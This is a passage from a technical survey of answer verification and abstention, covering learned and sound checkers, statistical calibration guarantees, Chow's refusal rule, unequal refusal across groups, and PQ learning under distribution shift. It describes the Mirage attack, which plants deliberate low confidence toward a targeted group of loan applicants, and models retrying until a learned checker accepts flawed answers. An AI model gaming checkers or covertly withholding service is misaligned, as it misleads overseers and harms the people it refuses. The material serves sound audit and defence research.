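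Checking only the highest scores also stayed within the budget, but an operator would not have known in advance that 47% was enough. The audit cut the number of full calculations by 29% to 75% across the three grids. In a test over thousands of groups of outages, the overload rate exceeded the budget in 5.8% of groups on one grid and in none on the other two, where up to 10% was permitted on each grid.

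The audit saves less computation when the score becomes less reliable. In one experiment, Manoharan replaced the usual way of dividing generation among power plants with a controller that minimized cost and ignored possible outages. The overall rate of overloads rose from 30% to 61%. The historical threshold let through 16.6%, slightly over budget. The audit kept that rate at 4.3%, but it had to run 84% of the full calculations.

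The guarantee is weaker than strict N-1 security. It limits a rate, so some skipped outages may still cause overloads, and 15% is a high limit for a power grid. With a 1% limit, the procedure checked every outage on the two smaller grids, so it saved nothing there. The guarantee also covers only overheated lines, not voltage problems, and one of its premises is that the full calculation, a physical model, describes the real grid correctly.

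### Guarantees that are rarely issued

Random audits are practical for a grid because a computer can find the right answer for one outage in about 12 milliseconds. When an expert has to grade each case, a developer may have only a few hundred labels or fewer. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) examines how useful statistical guarantees are with so few labels.

In the study, seven small open-weight language models solved school-level math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The models were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B. A score, such as the model's confidence or a reading of its internal activity, estimated whether each solution was correct. The procedure then used 67 to 158 graded problems to look for a score threshold above which the error rate would stay below a target. If it couldn't establish one, it issued no guarantee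 and accepted no answers.

The guarantee allows the procedure to fail in up to a share δ of calibration draws, where each draw is a random set of graded problems. But a draw that produces no threshold counts as a success, because a system that accepts no answers makes no mistakes. If the procedure issues a threshold in a share p of draws, the chance that an issued threshold is wrong can be as high as δ/p. For δ = 10% and p = 20%, that is 50%. With the same δ, if p is 10% or less, every issued threshold could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

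Balaji tested this in simulations where the true error rates were known. The standard procedure failed in at most 0.3% of calibration draws, far below the permitted 10%. In one setting, however, it issued a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds were wrong, or about 0.3% of all draws. In another, it issued only two thresholds in 20,000 draws, and both were wrong.

These errors were usually small. In the settings with enough failures to measure, the median failed threshold exceeded its target by 4% to 12% of that target. The problem also largely disappears when the score is good and the target is not too strict. In a setting where the procedure issued a threshold in 56% of draws, only 0.3% of the issued thresholds were wrong. An operator therefore needs to know both how often a procedure issues a guarantee and how often it fails.

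Balaji then applied thresholds calibrated on GSM8K to other benchmarks, including science questions, commonsense questions and logic puzzles. Across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the model's ordinary error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. This pattern is partly expected, because the target was the model's ordinary error rate on GSM8K. It matters more that the thresholds hardly filtered out any mistakes after the shift, since the median error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers on the new task.

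### Checkers that learn

A learned checker is a model that judges whether an argument is correct. People often use one because nobody knows how to write a formal checker for the task. It has no proven bound on its soundness error, the probability that it accepts a false claim, and it may be better at finding mistakes in some subjects than in others.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one language model (the prover) defend its answers to another (the checker). The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five claims. The checker could accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim, usually for up to 12 turns. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the checker accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

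This worked well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as checker, 84.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, 97.6% of the accepted answers were right, 34.8 percentage points more than the rest.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, the gap nearly vanished for one pair of models and reversed for another.

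| Prover | Checker | Share accepted | Right if accepted | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With the weakest pair, a user would have done better to trust the answers the checker did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both models at once, so it does not isolate the checker's effect. Even with the strongest pair, 41% of accepted answers were wrong. Newer models would probably do better on these questions, but any learned checker may have the same difficulty at the limit of its knowledge.

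The gap is a difference between two accuracies, so an operator has to know the right answers to calculate it, although Sedoc and colleagues describe its collapse as a warning that doesn't require them. On unfamiliar questions, calculating the gap again requires a fresh labeled sample.

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study what guarantees a learned checker could have. They consider a developer who chooses a checker from N candidates, one of which is perfect. The simplest goal is a low error rate on random arguments from the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the developer can learn a checker with an error rate of at most e from (ln N + ln(1/δ))/e labeled arguments. For a million candidates and e = δ = 1%, that is about 1,840 arguments. The result gives no guarantee for kinds of arguments that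 were rare or absent in training.

Balcan and colleagues also define a "trustable" checker, which must reject every faulty argument on most problems from the training distribution. This protects against a prover that invents new kinds of bad argument. Training such a checker requires more informative data, including reference solutions for each problem and examples of every way to depart from them by one step. The guarantee no longer applies if the distribution of problems changes.

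A third method keeps every candidate that agrees with the training data and accepts an argument only if all of them accept it. If the original set contains a perfect checker, that checker always remains, so the combined checker never accepts a faulty argument on any problem, familiar or not. Under shift it can only become too strict, like a proof gate. However, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to N instead of its logarithm, and the assumption that the set contains a perfect checker would be hard to justify for a language model.

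### Retrying until the checker accepts

The difference between a sound checker and a learned one matters most when a model can keep trying until it passes. Suppose a model receives 100 questions and always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong. A learned checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are independent. After one attempt per question, it accepts about 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, an error rate of 10%. If the model can make up to 20 attempts at each question, nearly all 50 right answers pass, but so do about 44 of the wrong ones (1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%). The error rate among accepted answers rises to 47%.

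If the learned checker is replaced with one that has a soundness error, s, of 0.001, the new checker accepts at most 50·20·0.001 = 1 wrong answer on average over 20 attempts at each of the 50 hard questions. If all 50 right answers also pass, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong. Retrying still adds risk, but the operator can calculate a limit on that risk in advance.

The limit applies even if the model learns from each rejection, because soundness holds against every possible prover. The checker must make fresh random choices each time, and the operator must count the attempts. The 24-round graph test described earlier has a soundness error of about one in 17 million, but a million attempts would raise the limit to about 6%.

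The grid audit can also allow for repeated attempts, because each new random sample has a known chance of misleading the operator. To keep 90% confidence across ten proposed operating points, the operator can require 99% confidence for each. With a 15% budget, this raises the smallest useful sample from 15 outages to 29, if the sample size is fixed in advance.

A learned checker gives the operator no such limit for each attempt. Its error rate on ordinary arguments does not apply to arguments that a model has revised after rejections. Balcan and colleagues point out that the checker's own feedback can cause this distribution shift. A model told that step 4 is wrong will replace step 4 and try again, and may eventually produce a faulty version that the checker accepts.

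Selecting from more solutions made the accepted answers worse in some of Balaji's experiments, but not all. Balaji compared up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. On Qwen3-4B, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 87% to 152% of the target when the score came from the model's internal activity, and from 78% to 112% when it came from confidence. On Qwen3.5-4B, the error rate rose similarly with the confidence score, but not with the internal-activity score.

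In Sedoc and colleagues' tests on GPQA Diamond, restarts raised the share of accepted answers from 54.5% to 79.8%, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 93.5% to 88.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the fall may be partly due to chance. The researchers did not test unlimited restarts, but they warn that reporting the first accepted attempt would make the checker's verdict look more reliable than it is.

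A developer can repair a statistical guarantee by calibrating it on answers selected the same way as those in use. Balaji tried this with the best of 32 solutions. Doing so restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average.

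## Refusing: what a missing proof says and what silence costs

When retries fail or take too much time or compute, the simplest response is to refuse. Refusing wastes more when the answers the model fails to prove are more likely to be right.

### The chance that an unproved answer is right

Let a be the share of inputs on which a model is right and b its proving rate, and suppose the checker's soundness error is zero. As in the divisor experiment, the model is then right without a valid certificate on a share a − b of inputs. It fails to prove its answer on a share 1 − b. Dividing one by the other gives

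P(right | unproved) = (a − b)/(1 − b).

The three divisor models that learned to write certificates show how much this chance can vary. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Amit and colleagues report for 1,000 test pairs.

| Training method | Unproved | Of these, right | Of these, wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript Learning | 397 | 385 | 12 | 97% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 217 | 206 | 11 | 95% |
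| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% |

The models make almost the same number of mistakes, and the checker rejects all of them, but it also rejects more right answers from weak provers than from strong ones. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to doubt the answer if the prover is strong, but only slight evidence against it if the prover is weak.

The reason is clearer in terms of odds. A rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers the model fails to prove. The first model fails to prove 39% of its right answers, so a rejection lowers the odds from 82:1 to 32:1. The last model fails to prove only 2.6%, so a rejection lowers the odds from 70:1 to less than 2:1. A rejection carries no information if the model can't prove anything, and it shows that the answer is wrong if the model proves every right answer.

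A small soundness error hardly affects these figures. It lets a few wrong answers through, which adds at most s(1 − a) to the numerator. With s = 0.001, the chance for the last model rises by less than 0.04 percentage points.

The sample size matters much more, because the 65% rests on only 40 unproved answers and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. The 65% is also an average over every kind of failure. An answer whose certificate has a formatting error may be much more likely to be right than one for which the model ran out of time.

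After a distribution shift, the operator knows neither the proving rate nor the accuracy in advance. The operator can easily measure the proving rate again by counting acceptances, but measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers. Suppose the checker accepts only 48% of the best model's answers on some new inputs. If the model is still right on 98.6% of those inputs, an unproved answer is right 97% of the time. If its accuracy has fallen to 60%, an unproved answer is right only 23% of the time, but the operator sees the same rejection rate as before.

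The acceptances show only that accuracy is at least 48%, so the chance that a rejected answer is correct could be anything from 0% to 100%. To estimate that chance, the operator has to work out the right answer for a random sample of the rejected cases, much as the grid audit did for line outages. If the chance is near 65%, about 90 cases would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

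### Chow's rule

Whether a 97% chance of being right is good enough depends on what errors and refusals cost. Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, compares the two. If the chance of an error is e and an error costs L, answering costs e·L on average. Refusing costs r, whatever the answer would have been. The system should therefore answer only if e·L is less than r, or

e < r/L.

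*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where the penalty for refusing is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no if it is below 0.2, and refuse in between. If the penalty for refusing is more than half the penalty for an error, the system should never refuse such a question, because even a coin toss is right half the time.

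Some errors are worse than others. For example, a count of primes that is off by a million is worse than one that is off by two. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) accounts for this with a version of the rule in which the AI refuses when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from refusing.

An unproved answer from the first divisor model has about a 3% chance of being wrong, so refusing to give it is worthwhile only if the refusal does less than about 3% as much harm as an error. The corresponding figures are about 5% for the second model and 35% for the third, though the sample is small and the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

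Suppose a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, perhaps because someone then has to run a slower program. For every 1,000 inputs, refusing all the first model's unproved answers is as bad as making 39.7 errors, while releasing them causes 12. For the second model, the figures are 21.7 and 11, so both models should release their unproved answers. The third model should withhold them, because its 40 refusals are as bad as 4 errors and releasing the answers would cause 14. Refusing unproved answers makes more sense when a model can prove more of its answers, and the third model, which proves the most, also does the least total harm.

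Chow's rule has recently returned in tests of language models. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates question-answering products that search a set of documents before replying. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a system is right with probability p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it should answer only if p is at least k/(k + 1). The study sets k = 4, which makes the threshold 80%. Most leaderboards use k = 0, so guessing never lowers a system's score.

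The neural-network verification competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. By the same formula, k = 15, so a tool should answer only if it is at least 94% likely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes giving models the threshold in mainstream tests, for example 50% with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer or 90% with a penalty of 9. A model can then refuse more often when the penalty is higher.

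All of this requires a good estimate of the chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probability estimates are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Distribution shift is a common cause of wrong estimates.

A language model may also use its own confidence badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B could refuse to answer but was given no threshold for doing so. It refused when its confidence was below about 39%. If that confidence were accurate, this policy would be right only where a refusal is about 61% as bad as an error. When the researchers specified a threshold, the model gave its confidence too little weight. A one-percentage-point rise in confidence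 offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

An operator who can't quantify the harm of errors and refusals can still compare the available trade-offs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs and has a 40% chance of error on each of 100 inputs, 10% on each of another 200, and 1% on each of the remaining 700. If its confidence reflects these chances, raising the threshold gives three points on the curve.

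| Inputs answered | Expected errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost if a refusal costs 0.2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 67 | 100% | 6.7% | 67 |
| All but the hardest 100 | 27 | 90% | 3.0% | 47 |
| The easiest 700 | 7 | 70% | 1.0% | 67 |

Each of the first 100 refusals prevents 0.4 errors on average, but each of the next 200 prevents only 0.1. Chow found that later refusals generally prevent fewer errors than earlier ones. If one plots the share of inputs answered wrongly against the share refused, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the chance of error above which the system refuses, because the next inputs to be refused have just that chance of error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) concludes that refusals are most effective at first and achieve less as the permitted error rate falls. If a refusal is as bad as 0.2 errors, the operator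 in the example should stop after the first 100.

A proof gate with a perfectly sound checker gives just one point on such a plot, with coverage b and zero risk. To answer more inputs, the operator has to release some unproved answers. For the first divisor model, releasing them at random would raise coverage from 60.3% to 80% at a selective risk of about 0.7%. A good confidence score could lower that risk.

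A proof gate can refuse far more answers than Chow's rule would. With well-calibrated confidence and a 90% threshold, Chow's rule withholds only answers that are less than 90% likely to be right, whereas the first model's gate withholds answers that are right 97% of the time.

A proof gate's advantage over a confidence threshold appears when the inputs change. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the inputs where its confidence exceeds the threshold, and after a shift it is just as confident but right on only 60%. Coverage stays the same while the selective risk rises from 5% to 40%, and nobody notices without checking answers. If the same shift makes answers harder to prove, a proof gate accepts fewer of them, and the operator can see the drop at once and investigate.

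### Which cases a system refuses

The cases a system chooses to answer are usually easier than the full set it receives. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in unusual detail. Its learned detector, also called SIFT, examines a language model's written reasoning and judges whether that reasoning actually produced the model's answer. It refuses to judge reasoning that looks too unlike its training data. In tests drawn from nearly 15,000 pieces of reasoning, it refused 51% of cases.

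| | Refused | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer of the language model was right | 48.1% | 67.3% |
| Case involved a change of language | 38.2% | 12.4% |
| Case involved a different language model | 41.7% | 15.1% |
| Average length of the reasoning, in tokens | 412 | 287 |

Combined with the refusal rate, these figures imply that SIFT refused about three quarters of the cases that involved a change of language or model, as one would expect from a test of familiarity. Its refusals were less closely related to wrong answers. It refused about 62% of the cases in which the language model's final answer was wrong, only somewhat more than the 51% that random refusal would have covered. Nearly half the cases it refused had a correct final answer.

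The correct-answer figures describe the model being examined, so they don't show how often SIFT would have been wrong if forced to judge. But they do show that SIFT's accuracy on the cases it judged can't be assumed to hold for all cases. Mohammad and colleagues write that the detector covers 49% of an easier-than-average set. When they compared it with a simpler detector and let both judge 70% of cases, the difference on their main measure of reliability could have been due to chance.

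The same problem affects reports about a proof gate. A company could truthfully state that its system had never released a wrong answer, even if it refused nearly every unusual question. A customer would need to know how often the system can prove its answers to questions like their own.

### Unequal refusal

The cases a system refuses may also come disproportionately from certain groups of people. Chow's rule ignores this if it treats every refusal as equally bad. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that refuse when their confidence is low. On five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts, refusing more often raised average accuracy, but the benefits were uneven across groups.

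On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers grouped the examples by the correct answer and by whether they contained negation words. When the classifier answered only half the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier refused more.

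Refusing can lower a classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers if it is often confident in its wrong answers. Suppose it is right on 60 of 100 cases in some group, and is highly confident in 20 of its right answers and 30 of its wrong ones. If it gives only the highly confident answers, 20 of those 50 are right, so its accuracy on the cases it answers in that group drops from 60% to 40%.

This can happen when a model relies on a clue that works for most patients. Jones and colleagues give the example of fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model trained on X-rays may learn to look for the tube, and so miss patients with fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis, because they may not have received treatment.

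Jones and colleagues tested whether the classifiers actively disadvantaged the worst-performing groups or merely failed to help them. They compared the classifiers with a baseline that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them without regard to group. The classifiers did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst-performing groups. When models were trained to be similarly accurate across groups before being allowed to refuse, refusing improved accuracy in every group, but this method requires knowing who belongs to which group during training.

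Later work has tried changing the refusal rule. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that predict whether someone has a high income. When refusal was based on uncertainty, the share of high earners mislabeled as low earners differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the widest gap between white men and black women. A rule that also refused predictions at high risk of being unfair cut the maximum difference between groups to 20 points but somewhat reduced accuracy.

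Such comparisons depend on the choice of groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers typically check fairness only for broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones. Its method refuses when the data provide enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup, rather than whenever a model's confidence is low.

Refusal rates don't always differ between groups, and a difference isn't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tests models that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly and that refuse 20% of predictions overall. Refusal rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. Rates did vary with age. They were 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this difference to how hard the older pupils' answers are to predict, and so doesn't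 classify it as unfair. An operator who wanted equal rates would have to set a separate threshold for each age group.

If a proof gate has zero soundness error, accepted answers are right in every group, so refusing can create a gap in coverage between groups but not in the accuracy of accepted answers. Suppose a model is right on 98% of cases in each of two equally large groups, but proves 95% of its answers for the first and 60% for the second. The second group then receives eight times as many refusals. The model's unproved answers are right 60% of the time for the first group and 95% for the second. An operator who saw only the combined figure of 91% would overestimate the accuracy of unproved answers for the first group and underestimate it for the second.

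Unequal refusal may also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes systems that advise human decision-makers in the United Kingdom but withhold uncertain predictions. A lender might use one to assess loan applications. Applicants from groups with little credit history tend to receive less certain predictions, so the system sends them to manual review more often, where they may wait longer and depend more on one loan officer's judgment.

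Applying the same uncertainty threshold to everyone can still be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The lender would have to show that the threshold is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing errors could be such an aim, but the lender would need evidence that withholding predictions reduces them and that a less discriminatory method would not be enough.

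Sargeant and colleagues argue that showing the uncertain prediction with a warning is easier to defend legally, because every applicant goes through the same process and the loan officer keeps the information. They are less sure that it leads to better decisions, because a biased officer might use the warning to justify overruling a favorable prediction. A proof gate could face the same legal challenge if the model proved fewer of its answers for a protected group, since requiring a certificate is also a neutral rule with unequal effects.

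### Deliberate abuse of refusal

An institution may also want its system to refuse certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that avoids openly rejecting a group of applicants because regulators might notice. Instead, it makes its model uncertain about them. The system then sends them through a long review or asks for extra documents, and some give up.

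The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage. It trains the model as usual for everyone outside the targeted group, but teaches it to give the right answer with low confidence for people in the group. If there are C possible answers, the training target assigns a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C to the right one and (1 − ε)/C to each of the others. With two possible answers and ε = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still favors the right answer, but a system that requires 80% confidence will refuse to give it.

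In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it. Accuracy within the targeted group also stayed at about 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The attack leaves a trace in the model's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model assigns 60% confidence to its answers, about 60% of them are right. After Mirage, the model assigns that confidence to many answers of a kind it gets right far more often. In the loan test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it reached 11 points at the confidence level the attack aimed for.

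To measure this gap, an auditor needs the model's true confidence scores, which a dishonest lender could falsify. The lender may also have a legitimate reason to keep its model secret. Confidential Guardian, the proposed remedy, deals with both problems through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The audit works as follows:

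1. The lender commits cryptographically to one model, so it can't switch to another during the audit.
2. It runs the model on a reference set of cases with known answers, and proves that the resulting confidence scores came from that model.
3. It sorts the predictions into bands by confidence, and proves that it did so correctly.
4. It proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every band. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

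The time and communication a proof needs depend heavily on the size of the model. For the small loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case, so an audit with 1,000 cases would take about 7 minutes. For a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take almost four days on the laptop they used for their benchmarks.

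The audit works only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group. As the researchers removed those people from the set, the attack became much harder to detect. An auditor therefore has to suspect which groups are at risk, or collect data broad enough to include them. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, because models can be poorly calibrated for innocent reasons.

Outsiders can abuse refusal too. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2023 study of systems that use a fallback when a certifier can't confirm an answer. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make many inputs fail certification, making the system less useful or much more reliant on human help.

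A dishonest operator could abuse a proof gate without changing the model's confidence. Suppose a divisor model returned the right answer, 6, to everyone, but sent the pair (1, −3) instead of (−1, 3) whenever a particular customer asked. The checker would reject every answer to that customer. Soundness doesn't prevent this, and a calibration audit wouldn't reveal it. An auditor would need to compare proving rates across customers with similar questions.

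If the operator makes the checker public and agrees to accept its results, the customer can take the question to another model and return with a proof, a remedy that a confidence threshold doesn't offer. This works because a valid certificate passes the checker no matter who produced it.

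## Guarantees for refusal when inputs can be anything

A proof gate blocks wrong answers on any input, but it needs a formal checker, and nobody knows how to write one for tasks such as reading X-rays or filtering images. Systems for these tasks learn from labeled examples, and a shift in the inputs can invalidate any error rate measured on those examples. Learning theorists have worked out which guarantees are still possible for such systems when new inputs can be anything.

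### Why always answering fails

Suppose the right answer for a number is yes if it lies inside some unknown interval, and no otherwise. A learner is trained on thousands of numbers between 0 and 100, all labeled no. The training data perfectly fit both a rule that the answer is no everywhere and a rule that it is yes only between 149 and 151. If all the new numbers lie between 149 and 151, a learner that always answers no is always right under the first rule and always wrong under the second. A learner that answers at random is wrong half the time under both. So no learner that must always answer can be guaranteed an error rate below 50%, however much training data it has.

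The new inputs can be close to the old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. A spammer who discovers an explicit image that a filter misses can send it repeatedly. The same can happen naturally. A model trained on lung scans from before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 to learn from, and then many scans with similar new abnormalities arrived together.

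A learner that may refuse can decline to answer near 150, but it still needs a way to decide what to refuse. It could refuse whenever two rules that fit the training data disagree. In this example, however, an interval could fit between any two neighboring training numbers, so the learner would refuse practically every new number, even if the distribution had not changed. To do better, it needs information about where the new inputs fall, but it doesn't need their right answers.

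### PQ learning and Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, where P is the old distribution of inputs and Q the new one. The learner receives n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled ones from Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result must satisfy

(share of Q answered wrongly) + (share of P refused) ≤ ε.

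The limit on refusals applies to P because no useful limit is possible on Q. For example, if all the new numbers lie near 150, the learner should refuse them all. The limit on P still rules out a learner that refuses everything.

The guarantee has two assumptions. The rule that links inputs to right answers must stay the same, so the guarantee covers covariate shift but not concept shift. The rule must also belong to a known class of limited complexity, measured by its VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can include or exclude each of two points independently but cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

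The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits the labeled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the new examples as possible, counting only those that the system would still answer.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new examples, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

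In the formal version, each candidate rule's score is its share of disagreements on the new examples minus n + 1 times its share of disagreements on the training examples. A single training disagreement lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than disagreements on the new examples can raise it, so Rejectron never refuses a training example.

Suppose there are 1,000 training numbers spread between 0 and 100, all labeled no, so h outputs no everywhere. Of 1,000 new numbers, 900 are spread in the same way and 100 lie in one narrow gap between two neighboring training numbers. Let ε be 5%. A rule that outputs yes only inside that gap fits all the training data and disagrees with h on 10% of the new numbers, so Rejectron refuses to answer there. No other gap contains more than 50 new numbers, so Rejectron then stops.

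The true rule also fits the training data, so it was one of the candidates. If it differed from h on more than 5% of the new numbers still being answered, Rejectron would not have stopped. So h is wrong on at most 5% of them, even though nobody labeled any. The refused gap covers about 0.1% of the old range, so the system will rarely refuse numbers like the old ones.

If the training data include some yes answers, the problem is easier, because every number between two yes answers must also be a yes. The only doubtful numbers lie in the two gaps between the outermost yes answers and the nearest no answers on each side. A learner that refuses in those gaps makes no mistakes.

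### How much data the guarantee needs

Each round refuses more than a share ε of the new examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A smaller ε allows more rounds and a more complicated region of refusals, which makes it harder to be sure that few inputs from P fall inside it. Up to logarithmic factors, the limit on refusals is d/(nε). This equals ε when ε is √(d/n), which explains the square root in the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system wrongly answers at most 2ε\* of inputs from Q and refuses at most ε\* of inputs from P, where

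ε\* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, with δ at 5%, the formula gives these limits:

| Labeled examples, and as many unlabeled | Refused on P, at most | Wrong on Q, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |

These are worst-case limits, and real results may be much better, but intervals are about the simplest class. When the distribution stays the same, an ordinary learner's error limit shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, so making it ten times lower takes ten times more data, compared with a hundred times more here. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this slower rate, even with unlimited unlabeled examples.

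A similar guarantee holds against an adversary who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm, and then replaces as many test inputs as they like. The defense works because Rejectron chooses its refusals after the adversary has chosen the inputs. A system that has to answer each input as it arrives can't do this, although it could run the algorithm daily and flag earlier answers for review.

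The assumption about the class of rules matters more in practice. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below √η. Cutting η by a factor of 100 lowers this limit only by a factor of 10.

### Usefulness falls as the shift grows

The guarantee limits refusals on the new distribution only indirectly:

(share of Q refused) ≤ (share of P refused) + D.

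Here D is the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 90% of new inputs come from the old distribution and 10% are of a new kind, D is at most 10%, so the system refuses at most 10 percentage points more of Q than of P. For a classifier trained on photographs that now receives only cartoons, D is 1 and the system may refuse everything.

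The error limit counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so it too becomes less reassuring as coverage falls. The guarantee with a million examples allows wrong answers on 3.1% of inputs. If D is 50%, coverage could be as low as 48%, and 6% of the answers given could be wrong. If D is 95%, coverage could be below 4%, and 88% of the answers given could be wrong. A proof gate with a small soundness error has the same weakness.

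The bound on refusals can be too pessimistic when familiar inputs only become more common. The density-ratio bound for failed proofs also applies to refusals. If the system refuses 1.5% of inputs from P and no input becomes more than five times as common, it refuses at most 7.5% of the new inputs.

### Putting a price on refusal

PQ learning guarantees few refusals on the old distribution, which an operator may no longer care about. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) instead assigns a loss of 1 to each error and a fixed loss r to each refusal, as Chow's rule does. Its algorithm chooses which new examples to refuse so that the total loss on them is as low as possible in the worst case over all rules that fit the training data.

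In the interval example with r = 0.1, refusing a number in the crowded gap costs 0.1 and removes one possible error from the worst case. The algorithm therefore keeps refusing numbers there until that gap is no more dangerous than the others. The average cost per new input is at most

r·D + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

The first term is the loss from refusing the part of Q that doesn't overlap with P, and the second is the usual bound for a learner whose distribution hasn't changed. For intervals, with 10,000 examples of each kind, D = 10% and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.010 + 0.006 = 0.016. Refusing everything would give a loss of 0.1. With the same amount of data, Rejectron's theorem allows errors on 26% of inputs.

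The new bound avoids the square root because it includes no separate guarantee about refusals on P. It also holds only on average over random samples, whereas Rejectron's holds with high probability. But it suggests that PQ learning needs much of its data only for the guarantee about refusals on P, which many operators could do without.

### Making the algorithms practical

Both methods rely on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, including contradictory ones. This is computationally very hard for many classes of rules. The Slice-and-Dice algorithm, from Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), needs a weaker subroutine. The algorithm separates inputs that the classifier labels yes from those it labels no. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to tell new inputs from old ones, and refuses those that are clearly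 new. The subroutine must avoid labeling old inputs as new, but it can miss some new ones.

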